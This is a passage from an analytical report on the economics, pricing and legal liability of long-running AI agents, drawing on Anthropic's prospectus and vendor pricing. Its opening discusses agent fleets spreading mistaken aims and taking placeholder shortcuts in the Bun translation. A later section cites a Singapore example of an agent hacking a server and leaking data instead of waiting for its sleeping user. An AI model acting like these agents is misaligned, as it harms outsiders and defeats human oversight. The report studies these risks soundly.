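The reply is right about what a fleet can achieve, and a fleet that pursued a harmful goal for a week would be just as harmful even if each worker lasted only an hour. But the risk argument also depends on the agents having aims that people can't easily find or change. Carlini could read his agents' goal in a text file and end the project by stopping a script. Sumner changed the behaviour of a whole fleet with one sentence. A single model that had acquired a lasting aim in training would be much harder to correct.

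Short assignments don't guarantee, however, that a fleet will pursue only the goals in its instructions. The agents that filled Bun with placeholders had no long-term plan. They were copies of the same model, and many of them took the same shortcut when given the same instruction. If training gives a model a bad tendency, every new worker will have it. Fleets can also pass on habits through their notes. In Cursor's newer system, the agents write a shared guide that every agent receives when it starts. The only rule is a limit on the guide's length. The guide should help later agents avoid repeating mistakes, but it could also spread a mistaken aim unless a person reads it.

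### Who pays for an always-on agent

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is one of the always-on products that drew attention in 2026. Prakash groups it with Claude Code because both run on the same basic loop. Downloads of such programs show interest in a free product, but they don't distinguish people who rely on it for a year from people who delete it that evening. Better evidence of demand would be the number of people who, after several months, still had an agent handling events and were still paying for the model behind it.

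The large vendors' offers are mostly evidence of supply. In November 2026 Anthropic described a "resurgence" of always-on agents and said customers had begun to ask how to build them into their own products. Such questions are stronger evidence of demand than a product launch, but weaker than purchases. Anthropic attributes the resurgence to better judgment and lower costs, and says that Claude Opus 5.5 costs 78% less per solved task than its predecessor on a benchmark of long coding tasks. The saving on typical workloads is 40%, which is probably closer to the saving for an agent that runs for a few seconds at a time.

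Prakash expects demand to come from work that companies neglect because it needs occasional attention over several weeks, such as guiding a small customer through the setup of a product or tracking a patient's referrals. That seems plausible, and Monks is preparing to sell something similar. Its marketing agents will wait for a new trend, a run of comments or a failing post, then respond. Digiday reports that one client will move its social media work to this system early next year. Other clients want a central register where they can switch each agent on or off, see what it spends and rate its work.

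Even if such agents had loyal, paying users, that would be little evidence of demand for long runs, because those users are paying for an agent that is available when an email arrives. If the agent is active 1% of the time, which is Cloudflare's figure, it works for about seven hours in a 30-day month, in stretches that may last only seconds.

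## What agent revenue shows

A vendor's revenue can show how much customers pay for agents and how unevenly they spend, but not whether the agents run for seconds or for a whole weekend. In October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts for the first time.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the American public, is dated 26 October. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had postponed its listing until 2027, so it had no public prospectus then that might have shown what Codex earns.

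Sellers describe their income in three ways that are easy to confuse. *Booked revenue* is what a company has earned for services it has delivered. An *annualised run rate* projects revenue from a recent month or so over a full year, so a fast-growing product's run rate is higher than its booked revenue for the past year. *Contract value* is what customers have agreed to pay, whether or not an agent has done any work yet.

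| Revenue | Period | Amount | Kind of figure | What customers received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, total | July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Booked | Everything it sells |
| Anthropic, total | January–September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Booked | Everything it sells |
| Metered use | January–June 2026 | $13.06 billion | Booked | Tokens, for any purpose |
| Subscriptions | January–June 2026 | $3.22 billion | Booked | Chat, office work and coding |
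| Claude Code | February 2026 | over $2.5 billion a year | Run rate | Coding, from quick fixes to long jobs |

The totals come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The split between metered use and subscriptions comes from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced the Claude Code figure with a funding round. That figure overlaps with both metered and subscription revenue, because some customers use the tool through a subscription and others pay for tokens.

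Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and the third quarter of 2026 alone brought in more than three times as much as all of 2025. Revenue per dollar spent on computing also rose, from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so customers were not just taking advantage of prices far below cost.

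Claude Code's run rate had more than doubled in the first weeks of 2026, and businesses accounted for over half of it. The run rate works out at about $208 million a month, or 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first quarter. The comparison is rough because it sets a run rate against revenue, and it is now old. The October prospectus left the company's overall run rate blank, as Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) notes, so it gave no newer run rate, even for the whole company.

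### What the customer receives

For the question of multi-day work, we would like to divide agent revenue into four classes:

- interactive coding help
- customer-service conversations that last minutes
- single steps in a process run by business software
- delegated jobs that last hours or more

Some products fit one class fairly well. Intercom's Fin and Sierra's agents mainly answer customers' questions. Salesforce's Agentforce and ServiceNow's agents mostly carry out steps inside software that companies already use to manage sales or internal requests. Cognition's Devin is closer to the last class, because a programmer can assign it a whole coding job, though many such jobs are small. Cursor sells both an editor for interactive work and the long-running agents described in the previous section, so its total revenue is a poor measure of demand for long-running agents unless the two are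 separated.

Anthropic's revenue is much harder to sort. All of the Claude Code revenue is for coding, but we can't tell how much came from 45-second repairs and how much from overnight rewrites. The $13.06 billion of metered revenue could include all four classes. Nearly half of the API records in the Anthropic Economic Index were for coding, so if coding requests cost as much as others, roughly $6 billion of that half-year's metered revenue was for coding. The amount may be higher, since coding agents tend to send long inputs. The rest could be for customer emails, insurance claims, market research or almost anything else.

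It is also hard to tell how much subscription revenue comes from agents, because one monthly fee can cover chat, Cowork and Claude Code. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat product in September, so that users can go from a simple question to a job with many steps in the same conversation. This makes the split harder to measure, and even Anthropic may struggle to tell which subscriptions are for an agent.

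In the prospectus, Anthropic describes its products as steps towards "Virtual Collaborators", which it defines as "AI systems that work alongside humans to perform complex, multi-step work". 华尔街见闻 describes a chart there that presents these collaborators as the third generation of AI products, after chatbots and assistants built into a single program. These products can accept a goal and work on it autonomously for a long time. This is good evidence of what Anthropic wants investors to think it will sell. But the definition is broad enough to include agents that finish in a minute or have every change checked by a programmer.

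Adding different companies' revenue together would count some spending twice. If a customer pays $100 for a coding product built on Claude, and the company selling it pays $60 of that to Anthropic, the two companies can correctly report a total of $160 in agent revenue, even though the customer spent only $100.

### Who spends the most

The heaviest agent users cost their employers far more than people who only chat. In the third quarter of 2026, users on the Claude Enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code cost under $75 a month on average. 华尔街见闻 reports that the top 5% of Claude Code users on the plan cost about 20 times as much, or close to $1,500 a month.

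This is the only disclosure of spending by user in Anthropic's figures here. We can combine it with the average of $13 per active day for Claude Code at large companies. If developers use the tool 20 days a month, they spend $260 on average, and the top 5% account for about 29% of all spending. If they use it only 10 days a month, the average falls to $130 and the top 5% account for about 58%. The disclosure and the daily average come from different samples, so I conclude only that a small minority of users probably accounts for a large part of the spending.

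We can't tell from the $1,500 how long these people's agents run. It could pay for $75 of short exchanges on each of 20 working days, or for several long runs. Carlini's compiler cost just under $20,000, or about $3.70 per agent-hour if all 16 agents worked around the clock for two weeks. At that rate, a 48-hour run by one agent costs about $180, and $1,500 covers eight such runs.

Willison argues in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that coding and general-purpose agents finally gave the two companies a product that people will pay for on a large scale. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, but only about 50 million, or 5.6%, were paying subscribers. The gap between $75 and $1,500 supports his argument. But that gap may exist mainly because agents use many more tokens than chat does, and an agent that reads enough files can use a lot of tokens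 in ten minutes.

Spending is concentrated among companies too. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or around $8.3 billion, though none accounted for more than 10%. A customer that spends over a billion dollars in nine months may well be building Claude into its own products and leaving thousands of other companies to decide how long the agents run. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) also reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that these companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter.

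Customer counts don't show how long agents run either. A firm can reach $100,000 in a year with 33 developers who each spend $260 a month, or with no regular users and a single project the size of Bun's translation.

### How revenue can mislead

Suppose a company has 1,000 developers. In one month, 999 of them spend the average $260 each on short sessions, and the other spends $165,000 on an 11-day project like Bun's. The long project would make up 39% of the company's bill but only a tiny share of its logged sessions, so someone who looked only at the logs would conclude that the company had almost no use for long runs.

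Agent revenue can also lead people to overestimate demand for multi-day agents. Suppose a customer-service agent handles 50 million three-minute conversations in a year, at $1 each. The seller earns $50 million, and the agent works 2.5 million hours, equivalent to about 285 agents running nonstop all year. If revenue doubles the next year, the seller can truthfully say that demand for autonomous agents has doubled, even though no customer has asked for an agent that works longer than three minutes at a time.

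Some metered revenue doesn't reflect demand for finished work. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who violated its policies. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. A distillation script can run unattended for weeks, and in the accounts it looks the same as any other heavy use of the API.

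Fast growth in spending by existing customers is also ambiguous. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much (excluding individual subscribers). Longer runs probably explain only part of that increase. In Claude Code, model calls per instruction grew by a little over 40% between March and September. Even a full year at that pace would only have roughly doubled them, so more users, more instructions or more tokens per call would have to account for the remaining factor of 4.5.

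Revenue can also understate demand. Anthropic says in the prospectus that customers have wanted more computing than it could supply, but we don't know whether the unmet demand was for long or short runs.

### How much could be for multi-day work

The earlier estimates of how Claude Code's working time divides between short and long turns give some idea of the possible range. If spending is proportional to working time, we can apply them to the $2.5 billion run rate of February 2026:

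| Assumption about long turns | Share of agent time in turns over a day | Implied spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal curve | 0.0006% | about $15,000 |
| Heavier tail beyond 45 minutes | 0.3% | about $7.5 million |
| One turn in 10,000 lasts 48 hours | 14% | about $350 million |

All three rows are consistent with Anthropic's published percentiles, even though the largest amount is more than 20,000 times the smallest. I find the first row implausibly low, because a single project like Bun's would exceed it many times over. There is no direct evidence for the third. None of the rows covers agents that customers build themselves, where long runs are most likely.

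About 1,000 projects of Bun's size would make up 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or one project for every 12 of the 11,900 customers that pay at least $100,000 a year. That seems like a lot for a kind of project with so few public examples, though most companies would have no reason to write about theirs. At $180 each, it would take about 940,000 single-agent runs of 48 hours to reach the same 1%.

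The figures are strong evidence that businesses pay billions of dollars for agents, mostly based on usage, and that some people find them worth 20 times what a typical office user spends. They don't show whether multi-day unsupervised work is a negligible or a large part of that spending. The clearest evidence that anyone outside the AI developers pays for such work still comes from individual buyers, such as Monks and Cursor's customers.

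We could tell how much customers pay for multi-day agents if we knew what share of a seller's revenue in a given quarter came from unsupervised runs with more than a day of continuous computation. The calculation would have to count all the agents in a run together, leave out the time they spend waiting, and exclude the seller's own use. Anthropic would struggle to calculate this share for its whole business because it can't reliably group API requests into runs. In addition, 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customers themselves (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*). For those sales, the invoices and the record of what the agent did may belong to different companies.

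Cursor is better placed to publish such a figure. It offers long-running agents as a distinct feature, so it can see when a customer approves the plan, when the agent delivers, and how much the computing in between costs. Its customers can also choose between these agents and ordinary ones. If 10% of their Cursor spending went to runs of more than a day, long runs would be a serious business even if they were only one job in a thousand. Given that choice, a share well below 1% would be the best evidence yet that few customers currently want long runs at the price and quality on offer.

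## How agents are priced and what each price rewards

The way a vendor charges affects how long it wants its agents to run. A vendor that bills by the hour earns more from a run that takes all weekend, while one that charges only for finished jobs has to cover the cost of running the agent that long.

Under *metered pricing*, customers pay for the tokens, actions or hours an agent uses, whether or not it succeeds. Under *outcome pricing*, they pay only for a defined result, such as a resolved customer query. Many people instead pay a flat monthly fee for a seat (one person's access), with usage limits.

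### Current prices

The Claude subscription prices come from Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026), and the price of the largest ChatGPT plan comes from Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*. The token and hourly rates come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, and the other public prices come from Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* and from Intercom. Cognition sets the price of Devin's work units in each large customer's contract. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* gives no standard price because Sierra negotiates terms with each customer.

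| What the customer pays for | Example | Price | Who pays for a long run that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seat with usage limits | Claude Ultra, ChatGPT Pro | $200 a month | The vendor, though the customer uses up quota |
| Tokens | Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model | $3 per million read, $15 per million written | The customer |
| Actions | Salesforce's Agentforce | $0.10 per action | The customer |
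| Units of agent work | Cognition's Devin, for large companies | Set by contract | The customer |
| Tokens and session-hours | Claude Managed Agents | Token rates plus $0.08 an hour | The customer |
| Outcomes | Intercom's Fin | $0.99 per resolved conversation | The vendor |
| Outcomes | Sierra's agents | Set by contract | Usually the vendor |

The last column covers only the cost of the run itself, not any damage the agent does.

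Salesforce charges for similar work in several of these ways. When a shopper asks where an order is, the agent takes two actions, identifying the shopper and looking up the order, which together cost $0.20. The same question costs $2 under Salesforce's older price per conversation. A company can also pay $125 per employee per month for unmetered use. Under the price per action, customers pay for each step rather than for a result, although Salesforce (2025) presented it as a way to tie spending to results. In one of the company's examples, an agent looks up open appointment slots twice, and the customer pays for both lookups.

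None of the metered vendors charges much for time itself. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting customers' agents, charges $0.08 an hour, and only while a session is running. A 48-hour run therefore adds $3.84 to the bill, compared with about $180 for tokens at the rate Carlini's compiler project paid. Devin's meter also stops almost completely while the agent waits for a reply or a test suite, and its vendor, Cognition, puts idle sessions to sleep after five minutes by default. The stock-keeping agent's 23 days of waiting would therefore add almost nothing to its owner's bill or the vendor's revenue.

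### One job under different prices

Suppose an agent costs its vendor $5 an hour to run. It succeeds at a job 60% of the time if it runs for one hour and 80% of the time if it runs for ten. The vendor has to choose how long to run it in advance, because nobody can tell whether the job has succeeded until the customer inspects the work.

If the customer pays $50 per outcome, the vendor stops after an hour. The nine extra hours would cost the vendor $45 and raise the chance of payment by 20 percentage points, which is worth only $10. Continuing is profitable only if the outcome price is above $225, since 20% of $225 is $45.

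| Price | Vendor's average profit, one-hour run | Vendor's average profit, ten-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per outcome | $25 | −$10 |
| $225 per outcome | $130 | $130 |
| $400 per outcome | $235 | $270 |
| $6 an hour | $1 | $10 |
| Flat seat, fee already paid | −$5 | −$50 |

If an agent costs $5 an hour to run and the vendor charges $6, the vendor gains $1 from every extra hour, whether or not the agent succeeds. Charging $0.10 per action has the same effect if the agent takes 60 actions an hour, because that also brings in $6. Under a flat per-seat subscription, every extra hour costs the vendor $5, although a vendor whose agents always gave up early would soon lose subscribers.

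But a customer who pays by the hour can stop the agent. The nine extra hours cost $54 and raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, so they are worthwhile only if the result is worth more than $270. A rival agent that reached 80% in one hour would cost $6 instead of $60. Hourly billing therefore rewards long runs only when customers can't easily tell which hours were useful. Yet Cognition tells Devin's users to keep sessions short, give each a clear end, and split big projects into tasks that run in parallel, which it says also tends to improve the work. Cognition presumably expects to earn more by keeping customers satisfied than by billing them for wasted hours.

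Low outcome prices can also lead vendors to run agents for less time than the customer wants. If the result is worth $300 and the agent costs $6 an hour, the customer would rather pay for ten hours than for one, because the higher chance of success is worth $60 and costs $54. At $50 per outcome, the vendor still stops after an hour. An outsider who saw only the one-hour runs might wrongly conclude that the customer had no use for longer ones.

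Under outcome pricing, a cheap and reliable automatic test makes long runs more attractive to the vendor, who can stop the runs that have already succeeded and continue only the rest. Suppose a test after one hour shows that 60% of runs have succeeded, and half of the others will succeed by hour ten. Continuing one of those others for nine more hours costs $45 and brings a 50% chance of payment, so it is profitable on average at any price above $90.

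### From flat fees to meters

Flat-rate plans give each subscriber a reason to use as much as the limits allow. In an email to subscribers, reproduced in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic announced weekly limits from 28 August 2025, on top of the existing five-hour ones. Anthropic said that some people were sharing accounts or reselling access, and others were running Claude around the clock in the background. According to its statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), the limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, and one user on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of use.

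Continuous work was still possible under the new limits. Anthropic expected most users of its $100 plan to get 140 to 280 hours of Claude Sonnet 4 per 168-hour week. It expected them to get only 15 to 35 hours of the stronger Claude Opus 4, enough for a day and a half of nonstop work at most.

Heavy users still get far more than they pay for. In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every subscription plan that Anthropic and OpenAI sold. It ran long coding tasks on each plan until it hit the weekly cap, then priced the tokens at standard rates, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*. A $200 plan provided about $8,000 of use a month on Claude and $14,000 on ChatGPT. At the compiler project's $3.70 per agent-hour, $8,000 would pay for three agents working nonstop all month.

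Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* argues that flat plans were profitable only while most subscribers used a small part of their allowance, and that agents ended this. Suppose 100 people pay $200 each, and 95 of them each use computing that costs the vendor $100. The other five each use their full allowance, worth $8,000 at list price, which costs the vendor 40 cents on the dollar, or $3,200 per person. The vendor takes in $20,000 and spends $25,500. If the five had used as little as everyone else, the vendor would have made $10,000.

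Vendors have responded by metering more of their customers. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* describes a fixed fee per seat, with use billed separately at API rates and spending limits that a company's administrators can set. A long run might therefore stop because it has reached a spending limit, before anyone has looked at the work. Cognition's *New self-serve plans for Devin* (2026) introduced monthly plans for individuals and small teams that include a usage quota and charge in dollars for any use beyond it.

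For Claude's individual subscribers, the change has been much less steady. VentureBeat (2026) reports that in early April 2026 Anthropic barred them from using their plans to power other companies' agents, such as OpenClaw. In May Anthropic said it would allow this again, but with a separate allowance. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, told its users that from 15 June their Claude plans would have one pool of usage for Anthropic's own tools and another for third-party tools and automated scripts. Anthropic paused this change on 15 June, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), so automated use still counts against the ordinary subscription limits. In October it added monthly credits for metered use to its larger plans, equal to the plan's price ($100 or $200).

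Anthropic also announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would double Claude Code's five-hour limits because it had obtained more computing capacity. So the limits partly reflect a shortage of chips, not just a decision about which customers to serve.

At the end of October 2026, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to Ultra, the new name for its $200 plan. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that the weekly allowance stayed the same. These subscribers can now use their week's quota in one long run without pausing or paying extra. The change makes long runs more convenient but doesn't increase the total amount of agent work available, and it helps someone who wants to run ten agents at once for an afternoon just as much.

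### Demand at full price, or for a subsidy

People who ran Claude around the clock in 2025 clearly had a use for it, but they paid a flat fee, so each extra hour was free until the quota ran out. In the worked example, a subscriber would let the agent run for ten hours even if the result were worth only $20, because the extra hours add 20 points to the chance of success, which is worth $4. At $6 an hour, those nine extra hours would cost $54, which nobody would pay for a $4 gain. Continuous use on a $200 plan therefore shows that the plan was worth at least $200 to the user, but not that the user would have paid tens of thousands of dollars.

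Some programmers may well have been frustrated with the weekly limits because Claude had become indispensable to them, as Stark Insider (2025) concluded, but people also complain when they lose a bargain. Their behavior after the price rose is better evidence of demand. If many of the users who hit the limits went on to buy the same amount of work at metered rates, their demand was real at full price, whereas if they cut their use to fit the limits, it depended mostly on the subsidy.

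Cognition offered a free preview of Devin Review, which checks proposed changes to code, and many customers had it run on every commit. When Cognition began to charge, it switched these customers to one review per pull request, run when the request is first opened. A request with eight commits would then get one review instead of eight, unless the customer chose to pay for more. Cognition said charging would give it a better signal of which work customers "truly value".

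Good evidence suggests that some heavy use continues at full price. SemiAnalysis (2026) estimates that roughly the top tenth of customers provide most API revenue, and considers them very unlikely to cut back before the end of the year. It estimates Meta's spending at close to $50,000 a year per employee, at list prices. Willison, an independent programmer, values his own use at about $1,000 a month with each of two vendors at API rates, five times the price of their largest individual plans. These figures make it unlikely that cheap subscriptions explain most demand for agents, though they don't establish whether the same is true of long runs.

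### Deciding what counts as an outcome

Someone has to decide whether an outcome has occurred before the vendor can charge for it. Intercom charges a business $0.99 when a customer confirms that an answer from its agent, Fin, helped. It charges the same for an "assumed resolution", when the customer receives an answer and leaves without asking for more help. This includes customers who give up in annoyance, unless Fin detects their frustration and passes them to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. On the phone, where Fin costs $1.99 per outcome, Intercom also charges for a call that cuts off for any reason after Fin has given one answer from the business's content.

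These rules are crude, but they cost little to apply millions of times, and a mistake costs the buyer a dollar or two. Such low prices also leave the agent little time. If an agent costs $5 an hour to run, $0.99 pays for about 12 minutes of work, even if the agent succeeds every time.

Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) says that outcome pricing works only where software acts with a lot of autonomy and its contribution to the result is clear. If people still do much of the work, Sierra would charge by seat or use. If the cause of a result is unclear, it expects vendor and customer to argue endlessly about it. Sierra charges by the number of conversations for simpler jobs, such as directing callers to the right department.

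Multi-day projects often fail the second condition. If a customer changes the specification on the third day and the finished program is late, the contract needs a way to decide who was at fault. The vendor also has much more to lose. Suppose it takes on five projects that each cost $165,000, as Bun's translation did, and each have an even chance of success. It has to charge $330,000 per success to break even on average. Even then, there is about a 19% chance that at most one succeeds and the vendor loses at least $495,000. Over a million short conversations, by contrast, the failure rate is fairly predictable. A vendor may therefore refuse outcome pricing for week-long work even when it expects its agent to do well.

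The measure also has to capture what the buyer wants. Bun's translation passed every test in the suite and still had 19 regressions, so a vendor paid for passing tests would have received the full amount. Under a better contract, the buyer could hold back part of the payment for several months, much as Intercom cancels a charge when a customer returns. But the vendor would then wait even longer to be paid.

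### When an outcome price rewards persistence

Outcome pricing can reward long runs if the vendor is paid enough for the result. Sierra's examples of outcomes include completing a mortgage application, processing an insurance claim and persuading a subscriber to stay. If such an outcome earns the vendor $400, the vendor in the worked example makes $35 more on average by letting the agent run for ten hours.

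For many of these jobs, following up repeatedly takes very little computing. Suppose a vendor earns $100 when a customer completes an insurance claim, and the customer hasn't sent a document. A reminder costs $0.50, so it pays for itself if it raises the chance of completion by more than half a percentage point. Waiting a week between reminders costs almost nothing. The vendor therefore has good reason to build an agent that keeps asking for two months, even if it works for only a few minutes in total. Under this contract, the vendor loses no money if the tenth reminder irritates the customer.

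The vendor may still want a person to help the agent, however. Sierra says that when it charges for outcomes, the method can change, including "whether there's a person in the loop". Suppose that, after the first hour of the $400 job, $50 of a person's time spent correcting the work would raise the success rate from 60% to 90%. The vendor's average profit would be $305, compared with $270 for the ten-hour unsupervised run, so it would pay for the person.

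A higher price also makes it more profitable to game the measure. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin accepts a potential buyer as meeting the customer's criteria for a sales call and $0.99 when Fin rejects them, so it earns $9 more on each doubtful case that Fin accepts. This needn't lead to abuse, because the customer sets the criteria and its salespeople would notice if too many calls were useless. But a vendor whose customers check less carefully could profit from an agent that accepts too many people.

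Outcome pricing can reward bad behavior even if nobody intends it to. Sierra continues to tune its agents after customers start using them, and it says that outcome pricing gives it a reason to do so. If a vendor compares two versions of an agent and keeps the one with more billable outcomes, it may select one that solves more problems, or one that makes cancelling a subscription so tedious that people give up. Intercom's rules create a smaller incentive of this kind. Intercom earns $0.99 if the customer leaves after Fin guesses at an answer, but nothing if the customer leaves after Fin asks a clarifying question.

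A contract can also reward an agent for stopping. Intercom charges the same $0.99 when Fin follows the buyer's instructions to a step that tells it to hand over to a person. It charges nothing when a customer demands a person or when Fin can't finish the instructions. So the vendor keeps its fee if the agent stops at a checkpoint the buyer planned, but not if it stops because it has run into trouble.

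## Liability, insurance and rules that require human oversight

Outcome pricing protects a buyer from paying for a failed run, but not from damage the agent does while working. An agent that deletes a database or orders ten times too many parts can cost its owner far more than the computing did. Some legal rules address this risk by requiring a person to take part in a decision, while others let software decide and make somebody pay if the decision causes harm.

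Liability stops holding back latent demand for unsupervised work once agents are reliable enough, but a rule that requires human approval adds a cost however reliable they become. Suppose an agent places purchase orders, and a bad order costs the company €100,000. A manager can check an order for €50 of working time and catches nine bad orders in ten. If one order in 100 is bad, each check prevents €900 of losses on average, so the company keeps checking. If only one in 10,000 is bad, each check prevents €9 of losses, so the company stops. It should stop once fewer than about one order in 1,800 is bad, but if a rule requires the manager's approval, it must keep paying €50 an order.

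### Rules that require a person

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring people or assessing credit. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 14 requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Two people must do so separately, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

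Article 14 therefore allows long runs in high-risk work, but probably not if nobody is watching. A recruitment agent could spend three days ranking 5,000 applications without asking anyone for approval, as long as a trained person could follow its work and stop it. If it ran from Friday evening to Monday morning with nobody on call, the employer would struggle to show that its oversight was effective.

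The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company that uses the system to itself assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The company must also follow the developer's instructions. So if the instructions for a recruitment agent call for a human check after every 100 applications, the employer is legally required to do those checks, even though they are not in Article 14.

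None of these duties applies yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates have until 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The oversight duties therefore can't have directly prevented anyone from using a long-running agent in 2026, though companies may be preparing early. National rules could still be stricter. Osborne Clarke (2026) reproduces a provision that lets member states keep laws that protect workers better and lets unions negotiate agreements that do so.

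Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A token human sign-off may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

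California has taken a similar approach to dismissals. Its "No Robo Bosses Act" bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision using either the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation, though lawsuits could cost an employer more. It doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review expects the courts to test this gap (*California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). Cautious employers may therefore add a human check even where the law doesn't require one.

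Professional rules also reserve certain judgments for people. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes another California law, AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. A third law bars lawyers from handing core work entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

All these rules apply to particular decisions or uses, and none limits how long an agent may work. They mostly require a person to review the result at the end. For example, an agent could examine a company's expense claims for three days and conclude that an employee had committed fraud. Under the California law, a person would have to corroborate that conclusion before the company fired the employee, but nobody would have to interrupt the agent during the three days. A hospital's agent could also prepare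 a treatment plan overnight for a doctor to judge in the morning.

### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

The most widely cited case about a company's responsibility for its AI began in 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, by Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, describes the airline's argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a Canadian small-claims tribunal called this argument "remarkable", found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars.

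The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a company with an autonomous agent would find it hard to avoid liability under the same reasoning. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The ruling doesn't require employees to review messages before they are sent, but a company that lets an agent negotiate with customers all weekend can therefore expect to be held responsible for what the agent tells them, even if no employee saw the messages.

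It is less clear who pays when an agent harms an outsider by doing something nobody asked for. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question of harm to consumers "wide open". The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes an example from a Singapore working group's discussion paper of May 2026. A woman tells her agent to sign her up at midnight for a class. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. The agent's reasoning shows that it would normally have checked with her first, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

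In this case, the agent kept going past an obstacle when nobody was available to ask. To win a negligence claim, the victims would have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused the loss. That could be hard because one company built the model, another built the tools around it, a third ran the server, and the woman only asked for a place in a class. Hawthorne adds in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that even reasonable care may not eliminate the risk that agents harm outsiders. If so, a victim could suffer a loss even though everyone in the chain had been careful.

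The EU's revised Product Liability Directive avoids part of this problem for consumers, because they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable when defects cause injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data files. A family whose household agent wiped its photographs could have a claim, which gives developers a reason to make consumer agents safer. A company whose agent ordered the wrong parts could not claim under the directive, which leaves most losses between businesses to their contracts.

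Those contracts often leave the risk with the buyer. Suppliers of business software commonly cap their liability at roughly what the customer paid over the past year. Under such a cap, a company that pays €24,000 a year for an agent and loses €100,000 can recover at most €24,000, and usually only if the supplier was at fault. Some banks' terms put even more of the risk on customers who use other companies' agents. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that from 24 November 2026 Wells Fargo treats every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer, and accepts no duty to monitor the agent. JPMorgan Chase's new terms, effective from January 2027, treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own.

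Customers can still run agents for as long as they like under such terms. But if an agent empties a customer's account overnight, the bank can argue from the contract that the customer approved it, so customers have good reason to limit what their agents can do unsupervised.

### What insurers will cover

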